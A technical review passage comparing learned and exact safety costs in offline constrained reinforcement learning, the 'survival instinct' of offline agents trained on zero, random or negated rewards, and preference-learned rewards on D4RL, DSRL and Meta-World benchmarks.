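An agent can keep costs low more easily by doing little. With the learned V, HalfCheetah earned a return of 544, compared with 2,596 for a policy that cloned every recording, and Hopper and Swimmer earned 76 and 15. The exact step cost led to a higher return than the learned V on eight of the nine tasks. The exception, Walker2d, is the best evidence for the learned V, which led to both a higher return and a lower cost on that task.

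The oracles' results also look too poor to be a fair test of exact costs. On HalfCheetah, training with the exact step cost produced a policy with a cost of 235, more than twice the 106 from cloning everything with no safety information. Exact cost information shouldn't make an agent less safe than having none, though the runs varied widely.

The same β probably doesn't suit both signals equally well. Exact costs are equal on most steps, so most steps get similar weights and the policy stays close to an ordinary clone. The learned V varies by several units from state to state, so at β = 0.1 some steps get almost no weight and others get the maximum. When Haroon and Fleming raised β to 3, which evens out the weights, the learned V did badly too, with costs of 173 on HalfCheetah and 126 on Ant. They report no such test for the oracles. A fair comparison would use the best β for each signal.

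The last column of the table is stronger evidence against the rule. Haroon and Fleming trained a network on the true future costs and used a learned model of the simulator to compare each recorded action with the alternatives. The resulting policies were safe on five tasks. On four of those five, they had a higher return than the learned V under the original rule, and HalfCheetah's return more than tripled at the same cost of zero. The learned V in a similar rule was safe on only four tasks. Compared with it, the true costs led to a lower cost on seven of the nine tasks and a higher return on eight. The comparison is imperfect because the true-cost network also took the actions as input, but changing the rule reversed most of the ranking. Neither signal solved the three hardest navigation tasks when actions were compared with alternatives.

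Haroon and Fleming themselves conclude that the rule is the main obstacle, and they prove it for a simple case. An agent walks down a corridor and takes either a safe or a risky action at each step, and the cost limit is zero. A fifth of the recorded agents always act safely, and the others do so 70% of the time, so 76% of all recorded actions are safe. If safe actions get 20 times the weight of risky ones, the cloned policy acts safely at each step with probability

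$$\frac{0.76\times 20}{0.76\times 20+0.24}\approx 98.45\%$$

This policy completes 100 steps without a risky action about 21% of the time, and it almost never completes 1,000 steps without one. A policy that clones only the perfectly safe episodes never takes a risky action.

Exact costs are therefore enough to solve the corridor if they are used to select whole episodes. The learned V would be useless there, because every episode passes through the same states and V does not take actions as input.

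### Fifteen tasks, with and without episode selection

Haroon and Fleming then compared complete methods on 15 DSRL tasks, the five speed-limit tasks and ten navigation tasks.

| Method | Safety information | Selects whole episodes? | Safe tasks (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned filter | 1,000 comparisons and 200 yes/no labels | yes | 12 |
| BC-Safe | a yes/no label for every episode | yes | 12 |
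| Labels-only classifier | 200 yes/no labels | yes | 11 |
| CDT | the exact cost of every step | no | 5 |
| CPQ | the exact cost of every step | no | 4 |
| Contrastive preference learning | 1,000 comparisons | no | 4 |
| COptiDICE | the exact cost of every step | no | 2 |
| BC-Safe on segments | a yes/no label for every segment | no | 2 |

The learned filter beats CDT, CPQ and COptiDICE by a wide margin, although all three use exact costs. But the results in the table differ much more clearly by training rule than by signal. Methods that select whole episodes are safe on 11 or 12 tasks, whether they have many labels or few, while the others are safe on two to five. Contrastive preference learning, which trains a policy directly on the same 1,000 comparisons as the filter, does no better than the methods with exact costs.

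The comparisons add little to the number of safe tasks. A classifier trained on only the 200 yes/no labels is safe on 11 tasks, and with other label counts from 50 to 400 it is safe on 11 to 13. Some safety signal is still necessary, because a random selection of the same size is safe on only one task. Haroon and Fleming see the main advantage of the comparisons as letting the filter keep all 200 labels for checking the selection, whereas the classifier uses up its labels in training.

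Luck in the test episodes doesn't explain the filter's 12 safe tasks. Haroon and Fleming reran its policies for 2,000 episodes each instead of 100, and all 15 verdicts stayed the same.

CDT's result depends partly on the target cost that the researchers set. When they use the best of several targets below the limit for each task, CDT is safe on seven tasks instead of five. The two additional tasks are Swimmer and PointCircle2, where the learned filter fails and earns a lower return than CDT. On the eight tasks with goals or buttons, lower targets make almost no difference. On CarGoal1, CDT incurs a cost of 37.8 with a target of 25, and 40.9 with a target of 5.

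CDT did become safe when Haroon and Fleming retrained it on better data, the certified selections from the four tasks that had them. All 36 runs stayed within the cost limit, but half of them were on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, where CDT was already safe. On CarGoal1 and PointGoal1, its cost fell from about 37 to 7 and 5 respectively, but its return fell by more than 70% because the selection removed most of the high-return behaviour along with the unsafe behaviour.

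Haroon and Fleming call CDT the strongest method with full labels, but they did not test TraC. TraC would have been a natural comparison because it combines exact information with judgements of whole episodes.

### Graded scores and yes/no labels

BC-Safe and the learned filter are safe on the same number of tasks, but the filter's policies usually have lower costs. Haroon and Fleming compare BC-Safe with a version of the filter that has no certificate and keeps the estimated share of safe episodes. On the 11 tasks where both methods are safe, the filter's average normalised cost is 0.46, against 0.53 for BC-Safe, and the filter has the lower cost on nine of them.

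They attribute the difference to a graded signal. With a limit of 20, BC-Safe treats episodes with costs of 1 and 19 as equally good and discards one with a cost of 21. Its policy learns from many episodes close to the limit, so small copying errors can push it over. A graded score ranks the episode with a cost of 1 above the one with 19, so a filter can drop the borderline episodes first.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the filter in this comparison keeps about as many episodes as there are safe ones. If its score ranked episodes perfectly by cost, it would select almost the same episodes as BC-Safe. Its advantage must come from episodes that the score and the cost rank differently. Near misses are one possible example. BC-Safe keeps an episode in which a robot repeatedly passes within a few centimetres of a hazard, because its cost is zero. The filter may drop that episode,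 because its states resemble those of collisions and V gives it a low score.

Another experiment counts against the graded explanation. Haroon and Fleming retrained the labels-only classifier on the numerical costs of the same 200 episodes, replacing the yes/no signal with a graded one. The number of safe tasks rose from 11 to 12, but the new selection contained a larger share of unsafe episodes on 11 of the 15 tasks.

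The filter's lower cost often comes with a lower return. On the 11 tasks where both methods are safe, BC-Safe earns the higher return on nine. Both policies satisfy the constraint, so BC-Safe is better on those nine by the benchmark's objective.

### A learned cost that can only overcount

*Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) studies an agent that trains in a simulator and has access to the reward but not the cost. Between rounds of training, an evaluator sees some of the agent's episodes, divided into segments, and marks a segment as unsafe if it contains at least one unsafe state. The paper's method, RLSF (Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback), gives every state the label of its segment and trains a classifier on the labelled states.

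The classifier makes errors in one direction only, which follows from a short calculation. Suppose a state x, together with the action taken there, appears n_s times in segments marked safe and n_u times in segments marked unsafe. The classifier chooses the probability p that x is safe by maximising

$$n_s\log p+n_u\log(1-p)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$p=\frac{n_s}{n_s+n_u}$$

RLSF assigns x a cost of 1 if p is below one half (that is, if n_u is greater than n_s) and a cost of 0 otherwise.

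1. If x is truly unsafe, every segment that contains it is marked unsafe. Then n_s = 0, so p = 0 and the learned cost is 1, which is correct.
2. If x is truly safe, its true cost is 0. The learned cost is also 0 if x appears mostly in safe segments, but it is 1 if x appears mostly in unsafe ones.

The learned cost is therefore never lower than the true cost. If B is the expected number of safe states per episode that carry a false cost, then, leaving out discounting,

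$$\text{learned cost}=\text{true cost}+B$$

An agent that keeps its learned cost within the limit κ has a true cost of at most κ − B.

Suppose a warehouse robot may touch the shelves in at most 40 steps per episode. Approaching a narrow gap is harmless, but robots often scrape the shelf just afterwards, so the approach appears in 60 unsafe segments and 40 safe ones. Its p is 0.4, and it gets a cost of 1. If the robot spends 12 steps per episode on such approaches, it can touch the shelves in only 28 steps before its learned cost reaches 40. Its normalised true cost is then 28/40 = 0.7. A robot trained on the true cost may use the full allowance of 40 and often exceed it by chance. The robot trained on the learned cost looks safer in the results because its faulty cost function kept it further below the limit.

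The guarantee assumes correct labels, feedback on every state and a classifier that fits the labels perfectly. The margin also depends on segment length. If each segment is a single state, the labels are exact and B is zero. Chirra and colleagues used single states for tasks with small obstacles and whole episodes of 500 or 1,000 steps for the others, so the theory predicts a margin only for the whole-episode tasks.

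### RLSF against the known cost

As an upper bound, Chirra and colleagues trained an agent on the true cost with PPO-Lagrangian, a standard algorithm that raises the penalty for costs whenever the agent exceeds its cost limit. RLSF uses the same algorithm with the learned cost. A script generated all the feedback from the true cost. In the first six tasks below, the cost limit is zero and safety is measured by the percentage of steps with a violation. In the last four, it is measured by the cost per episode. The true-cost results come from the best training run, while the RLSF results are averages over six runs, which gives the true-cost agent an advantage.

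| Task | Each label covers | Known cost: return | Known cost: safety | RLSF: return | RLSF: safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle | whole episode | 45.3 | 0.40% | 36.4 | 1.90% |
| Car Circle | whole episode | 14.3 | 0.84% | 9.4 | 0.54% |
| Blocked Swimmer | whole episode | 22.6 | 3.91% | 16.1 | 0.01% |
| HalfCheetah | whole episode | 2787 | 0.42% | 2113 | 0.06% |
| Hopper | whole episode | 1705 | 0.19% | 1409 | 0.29% |
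| Walker2d | whole episode | 2947 | 0.16% | 2783 | 0.05% |
| Point Goal (limit 40) | one state | 26.2 | 34.2 | 24.7 | 35.1 |
| Car Goal (limit 40) | one state | 27.4 | 41.7 | 24.3 | 41.3 |
| Point Push (limit 35) | one state | 6.0 | 26.1 | 2.7 | 30.5 |
| Car Push (limit 35) | one state | 3.1 | 20.5 | 1.5 | 27.7 |

The pattern roughly fits the theory. With whole-episode labels, RLSF has fewer violations than the oracle on four of six tasks. With single-state labels, its cost is higher than the oracle's on three of four tasks and almost the same on the fourth. RLSF has a lower return than the oracle on all ten tasks, so it never does better on both measures.

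RLSF's safety wins are also smaller than they look. Chirra and colleagues treat all violation rates below 1% as equal, which leaves Blocked Swimmer as RLSF's only win and Point Circle as a loss. On Blocked Swimmer, they also gave the known cost to a second algorithm, which imitates its own good episodes and avoids its bad ones. It matched RLSF's 0.01% violation rate and had a higher return of 21.1, so RLSF's one clear win was over a weak oracle.

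On Point Circle, RLSF violated the constraint in 1.9% of steps, although the learned cost should only overcount. The theorem's guarantee applies only to a policy that meets the limit on the learned cost, and a trained policy may not quite meet it, especially if the limit is zero.

Chirra and colleagues made a closer comparison by training a four-legged robot, Doggo, in two ways that differed only in the cost signal. Both used PPO-Lagrangian, one with the true cost and the other with cost functions that RLSF had learned on a simple robot called Point. On the Circle task, violations were 0.18% with the learned cost and 0.63% with the true one, but the return was also lower with the learned cost, at 2.00 against 2.69. On the Goal task, where the cost limit was 40, the average cost was 37.3 with the learned cost and 40.9 with the true one. Only the first is under the limit, but each average covers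 just three runs, with reported errors of 6.8 and 4.8, so the result is better described as a match.

If a proxy wins because of a margin, loosening its limit should recover some of the lost return. Chirra and colleagues tried this on Car Circle, where the overcounting was severe, by adding a constant to the limit. Performance improved, and larger constants within the range they tested helped more. Too large a constant would remove the guarantee, and nobody knows B in advance. The reverse test is to give the oracle a stricter limit, as with CDT's lower cost targets, and compare returns at equal true cost.

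An agent can also become overcautious during training because the regions it visits determine the feedback it gets. If the learned cost is too high in some region, the agent avoids that region and never collects the feedback that would correct the error. If the cost is too low, the agent goes there and gets that feedback from the evaluator. Chirra and colleagues suggest this is why policies became overly conservative when training kept only the most recent feedback. The same process could produce a safety margin even with single-state labels.

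### OSIL and SafeMIL

*OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) directly compares learned and true costs in offline training. Its method receives a large set of high-return recordings with varying costs and 50 examples of high-cost behaviour, chosen using the true costs. It learns a cost function that rates the high-cost examples as more costly than the rest, then clones the recordings while penalising actions with a high predicted future cost. The comparison replaces the learned cost with the true one and keeps the rest of the method the same.

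The learned cost and the true cost performed almost identically on three speed-limit tasks, and the true cost did better on PointCircle2. On PointGoal1 and PointButton1, policies trained with the learned cost had low costs but lower returns than those trained with the true cost. These two results resemble the trade of return for safety in RLSF. The learned cost did not beat the true cost on both return and safety in any of the six tasks.

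*SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025), an earlier method from the same group, learns a cost function by comparing groups of bad recordings with groups of mixed ones. Its results need more careful interpretation because they are measured against COptiDICE, which receives the true rewards and costs and whose performance the paper describes as the best achievable. A normalised cost of 0 means the same cost as COptiDICE, and a negative value means a safer policy. SafeMIL came close to 0 on the speed-limit tasks.

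That is reassuring only if COptiDICE is itself safe. In *Certified Safety Curation*, which included the same six tasks, COptiDICE exceeded the cost limit on all six, by 40% on PointButton1 and more than tenfold on Swimmer and PointCircle2. The two studies trained it on different selections of recordings, so its costs may have been lower in the SafeMIL experiments. But a policy could match or beat COptiDICE and still be far over the limit.

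## Offline agents that succeed with zero, random or negated rewards

An offline agent can do well on a benchmark without any information about the reward. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained agents on rewards that were all zero, random, or the exact negative of the true ones. On some datasets these agents scored higher than agents trained on the true reward. This happens because offline algorithms tend to avoid situations missing from the recordings, and people usually stop recording when something goes wrong. The same explanation accounts for many draws between a proxy and an oracle. Clear wins for a wrong reward are rarer, and much of the largest one comes from a change to the data that the oracle did not get.

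### Five algorithms and three wrong rewards

Most of the experiments use D4RL, a public collection of recorded behaviour that many offline papers test on. Li and colleagues used three of its simulated robots: the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d, and HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner. The true reward is mainly for moving forward quickly. Hopper and Walker2d also get a bonus for each step they stay upright, and their episodes end when they fall. HalfCheetah's episodes always last 1,000 steps.

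Each robot has five datasets. "Random" comes from an agent acting at random, "medium" from a partly trained agent and "expert" from a well-trained one. "Medium-expert" mixes the medium and expert data, and "medium-replay" holds everything an agent did while training to the medium level. On D4RL's normalised scale, a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

Li and colleagues trained two provably pessimistic algorithms (ATAC and PSPI), two that are popular in practice (IQL and CQL), and the Decision Transformer, which CDT extends with a target cost. Each algorithm learned from the true reward, a reward of zero, a random reward between 0 and 1 at every step, and the negated true reward. They repeated each combination ten times and tested each policy for 50 episodes. Including 15 robot-arm tasks and the tuning runs, they trained about 16,000 agents.

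The table gives some of ATAC's scores. The column "true, no falls" is an extra control in which the agent had the true reward but no recordings of falls. HalfCheetah cannot fall in this sense, so it has no such control.

| Dataset | Cloning | True reward | True, no falls | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, random | 3.6 | 5.6 | 18.8 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| Hopper, medium | 53.3 | 84.8 | 88.1 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
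| Hopper, medium-replay | 26.7 | 101.5 | 99.4 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker2d, medium | 68.1 | 86.8 | 86.4 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Walker2d, expert | 108.3 | 110.2 | 110.3 | 108.0 | 107.1 | 107.8 |
| HalfCheetah, random | 1.9 | 2.2 | – | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 67.9 | 91.5 | – | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
| HalfCheetah, expert | 92.9 | 94.0 | – | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

ATAC scores higher with all three wrong rewards (zero, random and negated) than with the true reward on only two of 15 datasets, Hopper random and Hopper medium. More often, its scores with the wrong rewards are close to its score with the true one, as on the expert datasets.

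On Hopper medium, the wrong-reward agents scored higher because they stayed upright. They lasted almost the full 1,000 steps, while the agent with the true reward fell after 808 on average and the recorded agents after 457. The true-reward agent had learned to hop faster at a greater risk of falling. It earned about 12% more per step than the zero-reward agent but lasted 19% fewer steps, so its total reward was lower. Discounting may partly explain this, since the agents trained with a discount factor of 0.99, which gives little weight to a fall several hundred steps away.

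Changing the reward hardly affected the Decision Transformer. On Hopper medium it scored between 62.4 and 63.5 with all four rewards, probably because it predicts recorded actions and does not explicitly maximise a return.

### How avoiding the unknown can replace a reward

Li and colleagues explain the effect with a small grid that contains a key and some lava. An agent has 20 steps to reach the key and can stay there once it arrives. The true reward is +1 for the key, −1 for lava and −0.01 for any other action. Of the 500 recorded episodes, 100 follow the best route to the key and 400 walk into the lava, where the recording stops.

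Behaviour cloning copies the most common action, so it walks into the lava and scores −1.19. PEVI, a pessimistic algorithm, reaches the key and scores 0.92, the highest possible return, whether it is trained with the true reward or with zero, random or negated rewards.

PEVI computes values backwards from the last step. The value of an action is its reward plus the value of the state it leads to, minus a penalty of β/√n, where n is the number of times the action appears in the data at that step. If the data contain no action for a state at that step, PEVI gives the state a very low value, called the floor.

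Suppose all rewards are zero, β is 1, the two routes split at step 5, and the lava route reaches the lava at step 8.

1. The key route has 16 more steps, each with n = 100 and a penalty of 0.1. Its recordings run to the end of the episode, so nothing else counts against it. Its value is −1.6.
2. The lava route has four more steps, each with n = 400 and a penalty of 0.05, which makes −0.2. It then arrives at a state where the recordings stop. With the settings in the paper, the floor there is −13, so the route's value is −13.2.

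PEVI chooses the key route although the reward contains no information about keys or lava. Negating the true reward gives +1 for lava and −1 for the key, but the floor has a larger effect, so PEVI still values the key route more highly. The values are about −2.5 for the key route and −13.2 for lava, because the paper sets the floor one point lower for negated rewards.

Every action on the lava route is in the data, so an agent that merely avoids unrecorded actions one step at a time can still end up in the lava. PEVI avoids it because it looks ahead to the point where the recordings run out. Li and colleagues call this tendency the survival instinct, and write it as a constrained problem:

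$$\max_{\pi}\ V^{\pi}_{\tilde r}\quad\text{such that}\quad V^{\pi}_{c_\mu}\le 0$$

Here r̃ is the reward in the data, whether or not it is correct, and c_μ is an implicit cost of 1 for any state-action pair absent from the data. V is the expected discounted total of each. The problem has the same form as the safety problem in DSRL, with c_μ as the cost and a threshold of zero.

The constraint helps only if the policies that satisfy it are good, which depends on how people collected the data. In the grid, bad episodes end early, so the only way to stay within the data for 20 steps is to reach the key. Similarly, Hopper recordings end when the robot falls, and in the medium dataset an episode's score is almost proportional to its length. The recorded agents were also moving forward, so an agent that behaves like them without falling travels a long way.

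Li and colleagues call a dataset positively biased if staying within it leads to good behaviour. A dataset can also be biased towards bad behaviour. For example, if a warehouse stops recording whenever a robot pauses for a person, the long recordings will show robots that do not pause. A pessimistic agent would then favour driving on, and correcting the reward might not stop it.

### What the theorem requires

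Li and colleagues prove that an offline algorithm can learn a nearly optimal policy from a wrong reward under four conditions.

- The data include every state and action that an optimal policy would visit.
- The algorithm is pessimistic enough.
- The dataset is positively biased. Any policy that approximately solves the constrained problem, with any reward from a given set of wrong ones, loses only a small amount ε of true return.
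- The dataset is large, and some technical conditions rule out extreme cases.

The learned policy's true return then falls short of the optimum by at most ε plus an error that shrinks with more data and more pessimism. The policy is also unlikely to leave the region the data covers.

The third condition nearly assumes the conclusion, because it requires every policy that stays within the data to be good. The substantive part of the theorem is that pessimistic algorithms solve the hidden constrained problem, which Li and colleagues prove for ATAC, PSPI and several others. They also identify cases in which the third condition holds. One is data from an optimal policy, where staying within the data means copying an expert. Another is data in which longer episodes are closer to optimal, as in the grid. The wrong reward doesn't have to resemble the true one in either case.

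This advantage differs from that of reward shaping. A shaped reward guides learning towards the goal. A zero reward gives no such guidance, so the information about the task comes from the choice of what to record and when to stop.

### Estimating the bias of a dataset

The definition of positive bias covers all policies and cannot be checked directly, so Li and colleagues propose an estimate based on three training runs:

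$$\text{estimated bias}=\frac{\hat J^*}{\max\{\hat J^*-\min(J_{\text{zero}},J_{\text{random}},J_{\text{negated}}),\,0\}}$$

Ĵ* is an estimate of the best possible return, and the other three are the true returns of agents trained on the wrong rewards.

Suppose the best possible return is 100. On one dataset the three agents earn 92, 95 and 90. The worst falls 10 short, so the estimate is 100/10 = 10. On another dataset they earn 60, 45 and 20. The worst falls 80 short, so the estimate is 100/80 = 1.25. If the worst agent reaches 100, the estimate is infinite, as it is for ATAC on the Hopper and Walker2d expert datasets.

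The estimate depends on the algorithm as well as the dataset. With 100 on the normalised scale as the optimum, ATAC's scores on Hopper medium give an estimate of about 12. CQL's lowest score on the same dataset is 36.9, which gives about 1.6.

A low estimate also doesn't guarantee that the reward matters. On HalfCheetah random, ATAC scores 2.2 with every reward, including the true one, so the estimate is 1.02, close to the lowest value for an agent with a positive score. If a preference-trained agent matched ATAC's oracle on this dataset, researchers would learn nothing about its preferences. To detect this, they have to compare the wrong-reward runs with both the oracle and the optimum.

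### Where wrong rewards failed

HalfCheetah is the clearest failure. Its episodes all have the same length, so the survival instinct does not favor good recordings over bad ones. The medium-expert dataset contains both slow and fast running, and an agent can stay within the data by doing either. ATAC with the negated reward learned to run slowly and scored 41.0, almost the same as the average recording in the medium dataset, compared with 91.5 with the true reward. On the expert dataset, which contains only fast running, the negated reward did no harm.

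The medium-replay datasets cause problems for Hopper and Walker2d too. They contain behaviour from many stages of training, so they include many ways of staying upright, only some of which are fast. Li and colleagues point out that varied data can make an agent more dependent on a correct reward, which is a drawback if nobody can supply one. The usual advice is to collect data that are as varied as possible.

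Even on these datasets, ATAC, PSPI and the Decision Transformer did better than cloning with every wrong reward, though IQL and CQL did worse. On Hopper medium-replay, ATAC scored 65.7 with every reward set to zero, compared with 26.7 for cloning and 101.5 for ATAC with the true reward. If a preference-trained agent scored 80 there, most of that score would have been available without any labels, even though 80 is about four fifths of the true-reward score.

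### Two differences between the wrong rewards and the oracle

For Hopper and Walker2d, Li and colleagues removed the recorded falls from the data before training on the wrong rewards. This made sense, because an agent can stay within the data by falling if the data contain falls. But the oracle in the main comparison trained on the original data, so it differed from the other agents in both its rewards and its data.

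On Hopper random, removing the falls raised ATAC's score with the true reward from 5.6 to 18.8, about the same as the random reward's 18.4. The zero reward scored 22.6, but that difference is within the reported errors, so only the negated reward kept a clear lead. On Hopper medium, the wrong rewards' lead shrank from between 7 and 9 points to between 3 and 6. Li and colleagues write that removing the falls made little difference to ATAC and PSPI, which is true of most datasets but not of Hopper random, where PSPI's score also rose, from 7.2 to 17.1.

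Removing the falls from the data sharply lowered the scores of IQL and CQL. CQL scored 81.4 on Walker2d medium with the true reward and the original data, 2.1 with the true reward and no falls, and 2.0 with the zero reward and no falls. The missing falls are a more likely cause of both low scores than the choice of reward, even though the zero reward scored far below the original oracle. On the same dataset, removing the falls halved IQL's score with the true reward, from 78.4 to 39.3, while the three wrong rewards scored between 53 and 72. They beat the matched oracle only because the change to the data had lowered its score so much. Li and colleagues suspect that the values these algorithms learn become unstable without end-of-episode signals.

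The experiment also differs from real use in how settings were chosen. For every algorithm except the Decision Transformer, Li and colleagues tried up to four settings for each dataset and each reward, and kept the one with the best true score. They did the same for the oracle, so the comparison is fair in that respect. But this gave the wrong-reward agents some information about the true reward, and someone who had only a wrong reward could not choose settings this way.

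The selection on D4RL was also noisy because it used two trial runs per setting. For example, PSPI with random rewards averaged 101.1 on Hopper medium-expert in the trial runs but 58.8 in the ten final runs.

### Robot arms, and an oracle worse than cloning

The other 15 tasks come from Meta-World, where a simulated robot arm presses buttons, opens drawers or inserts pegs. For each task, Li and colleagues recorded ten episodes from a scripted controller and 100 from the same controller with random noise added to its actions. They tested the agents on goal positions that were not in the data.

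Meta-World normally runs every episode for 500 steps whether or not the arm succeeds, which would leave no difference in length for an agent to exploit. Li and colleagues changed it so that an episode ends on success and the data mark the final state as permanent. A failed episode still stops at 500 steps, but the data don't record what comes next. A pessimistic agent therefore treats success as safe and assumes the worst about what follows a failure. The researchers' changes thus partly created the bias in these datasets, and they state that the unmodified version would generally not have it.

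In the peg task, ATAC succeeded in 82% of episodes with the true reward, 88% with zeros and 92% with negated rewards. Cloning succeeded in 58%, so all three agents had learned something beyond imitation. The negated reward had a larger lead in the window-opening task, at 100% against 51% for the true reward, but only because ATAC with the true reward was a weak baseline, since cloning reached 98%. The same is true of closing a box, where ATAC reached 53% with negated rewards and 20% with the true reward, while cloning reached 57%. The true reward can also help a lot, as in the hand-insertion task, where ATAC succeeded 80% of the time with it and 36% with zeros.

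### Safety from ordinary algorithms

If an agent tends to stay within its data, removing unsafe behaviour from the data should make the agent safe. The theorem implies this if the remaining data contain only safe states and some safe policy can stay within them. Li and colleagues tested the idea on 16 SafetyGym datasets from DSRL. They deleted every recorded step with a non-zero cost and ran ATAC and PSPI on the rest, with the true reward and no safety constraint.

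An ordinary algorithm behaves the same way whatever the threshold, so for an agent with cost C the average normalised cost over the benchmark's three thresholds is

$$\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{C}{20}+\frac{C}{40}+\frac{C}{80}\right)=\frac{C}{34.29}$$

and the agent counts as safe if its cost is at most 34.29.

Li and colleagues compared ATAC and PSPI with the best specialised safety method for each task, taken from the results of Liu and colleagues. ATAC was safe on nine of the 16 tasks, including one where its normalised cost rounded to 1.00. PSPI was safe on six. The specialised methods were safe on seven, even though the best one was chosen separately for each task. ATAC and the specialised method were both safe on six tasks, and the specialised method had the higher return on four of them.

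ATAC and PSPI did badly on the four circle tasks, with normalised costs of 2.4 to 6.0, compared with 0.69 to 2.53 for CDT, the best specialised method on all four. Li and colleagues suggest that safe policies are hard to learn from these datasets, since other methods struggle as well. That can't fully explain PointCircle1, where CDT was safe with a cost of 0.69 and ATAC's cost was 2.79. Deleting costly steps may be too crude for such tasks. A robot speeding towards a boundary incurs no cost until it crosses, so the steps before the crossing stay in the data even when the crossing is already unavoidable.

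The experiment shows that filtering alone can provide much of the safety on this benchmark. It doesn't show that a wrong signal can succeed, because it used the true cost to decide which steps to delete and the true reward for training. The comparison left out the cloning baselines, including BC-Safe, which also filters by cost and is safe on most DSRL tasks. A method trained on safe/unsafe labels could also do well on this benchmark because of filtering. To credit its training algorithm, researchers would need to compare it with an ordinary algorithm trained on data filtered by the same labels.

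### Which tasks can test a learned reward

Two years before the work on the survival instinct, Shin, Brown and Dragan (2021), in *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning*, had asked which D4RL tasks were suitable for testing rewards learned from preferences. They replaced the rewards in each dataset with zeros, or with the dataset's average reward at every step, and measured how much performance fell:

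$$\text{degradation}=\frac{\max\{J_{\text{true}}-J_{\text{best trivial}},\,0\}}{|J_{\text{true}}|}$$

J_best trivial is the highest of the scores obtained without reward information, one of which appears to be the score of a random policy. Tasks were kept only if the degradation was at least about 25%.

Their published table covers 17 tasks and uses advantage-weighted regression, the weighted form of cloning that Haroon and Fleming also tested. With zero rewards, no outcome is better than any other, so all weights are equal and the method becomes ordinary cloning. On the five Hopper datasets, degradation never exceeded 1.2%, and on four of them training with the average reward scored slightly higher than training with the true one. Only five of the 17 tasks passed: two mazes, a traffic-merging task, a kitchen task and HalfCheetah random.

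The mazes are the most convincing of these. The recorded agent travels between randomly chosen places, so copying it does not lead to any particular goal. In the larger maze, the score fell from 134.6 with the true reward to 34.5 with zero rewards.

Passing the test is weaker evidence on HalfCheetah random. Its degradation was 539%, but training with the true reward gave a return of only 11.0, compared with more than 4,000 on the medium data, and dividing by such a small number inflates the percentage. The kitchen task passed at exactly 25.0%, but its scores were so low that those for the true and zero rewards both round to 0.3 in the table.

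A dataset can also fail the test because the algorithm is weak. Advantage-weighted regression earned a return of 468 on HalfCheetah's expert data, about a ninth of its return on the medium data. An algorithm that fails to copy an expert is unlikely to reveal whether the expert's reward matters. On HalfCheetah medium-expert, Shin and colleagues found a degradation of 16%, which would exclude the dataset. The same formula gives 49% when applied to ATAC's scores, with the three wrong rewards as the trivial ones. Researchers who want to use a dataset to test learning from preferences should therefore train on the wrong rewards with the same algorithm that will learn from the preferences.

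The later journal version of this work, *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, suggested that offline algorithms imitate the data when it comes from experts. Li and colleagues, who learned of it only after submitting their paper, confirm this and add an explanation for data from worse agents.

### New datasets, and the practice of 2026

Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024) did not use D4RL in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, citing both groups' findings. Their method, LiRE, ranks segments of behaviour in a list instead of comparing separate pairs. They tested it on new data they collected from Meta-World and from DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated robots. Most of their analysis uses medium-replay data, the kind on which Li and colleagues had found wrong rewards least successful for Hopper and Walker2d.

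Success on the new data does seem to depend on the reward, because a poorly learned reward lowered it sharply. When the arm had to press a button from above, IQL succeeded 88% of the time with the true reward, but only 10% with an ordinary reward model trained on 500 comparisons. When it had to close a box, the figures were 93% and 10%.

Some tasks are less informative than others. In the drawer-opening task, the ordinary reward model reached 98% and the true reward 100%, which could mean that the model had learned the reward well or that almost any reward would work. A run with zero rewards would show which, but Choi and colleagues do not include one in their main results.

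Researchers had other reasons to replace D4RL. *D5RL* (2024) proposes new robot datasets because scores on the most widely used ones are approaching their ceiling and the tasks may not resemble real ones. Harder tasks can still be biased. For example, if recordings of a realistic robot stop whenever it drops something, the longer recordings will still be the ones where it performed well.

Practice in 2026 is mixed. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) tests preference learning on one of the LiRE datasets and on ExORL, whose data comes from agents that explored without a task reward. Because those agents had no task, their data is less likely to favour the behaviour that a later test rewards. Zhou and Biyik's zero-reward run is an example of the control that Li and colleagues recommend.

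D4RL also remains in use. *GoldenStart* (2026) uses its ant mazes and robot-hand tasks to test agents trained with the true reward. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses medium-expert and medium-replay data from its walking and running robots to test learning from preferences. These two kinds of data are very different tests. With ATAC, zero rewards scored 106.4 on Hopper medium-expert, slightly above the true reward's 104.2, so a preference-trained agent could match the oracle there without learning anything from its labels. On Hopper medium-replay, zero rewards scored about 36 points below the true reward, a gap the agent would have to close to match the oracle.

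## Rewards learned from preferences that beat the true reward

A reward learned from preferences can train a better agent than the true reward does if it shows the agent sooner which actions are good. An influential 2017 paper reported such cases, and later theory explains how they can happen. The evidence from offline learning is weaker. Most preference methods that beat a true-reward baseline also used a different algorithm, or used labels from an expert that had already solved the task. When researchers kept the algorithm the same, agents trained on the true reward did as well or better.

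### Robots and Atari games in 2017

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained agents on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games without showing them the true reward. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agents and chose the clip in which better things happened. A reward model learned to predict these choices while the agent trained in the simulator to maximise the predicted reward. In other runs, a program replaced the people and chose whichever clip had the higher true reward. The oracle baseline was an agent trained directly on the true reward.

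On the robot tasks, agents trained on 700 labels nearly matched the oracle, and with 1,400 labels from the program they slightly outperformed it. Christiano and colleagues found this surprising. They suggest that the learned reward was better shaped because it was positive for all behaviour that usually comes before a high reward. For example, a robot may have to lean forward before it can run. The true reward depends only on speed, so the robot gets no reward for leaning at first. But clips of leaning often include the start of a run, so they win comparisons, and the model learns to reward leaning.

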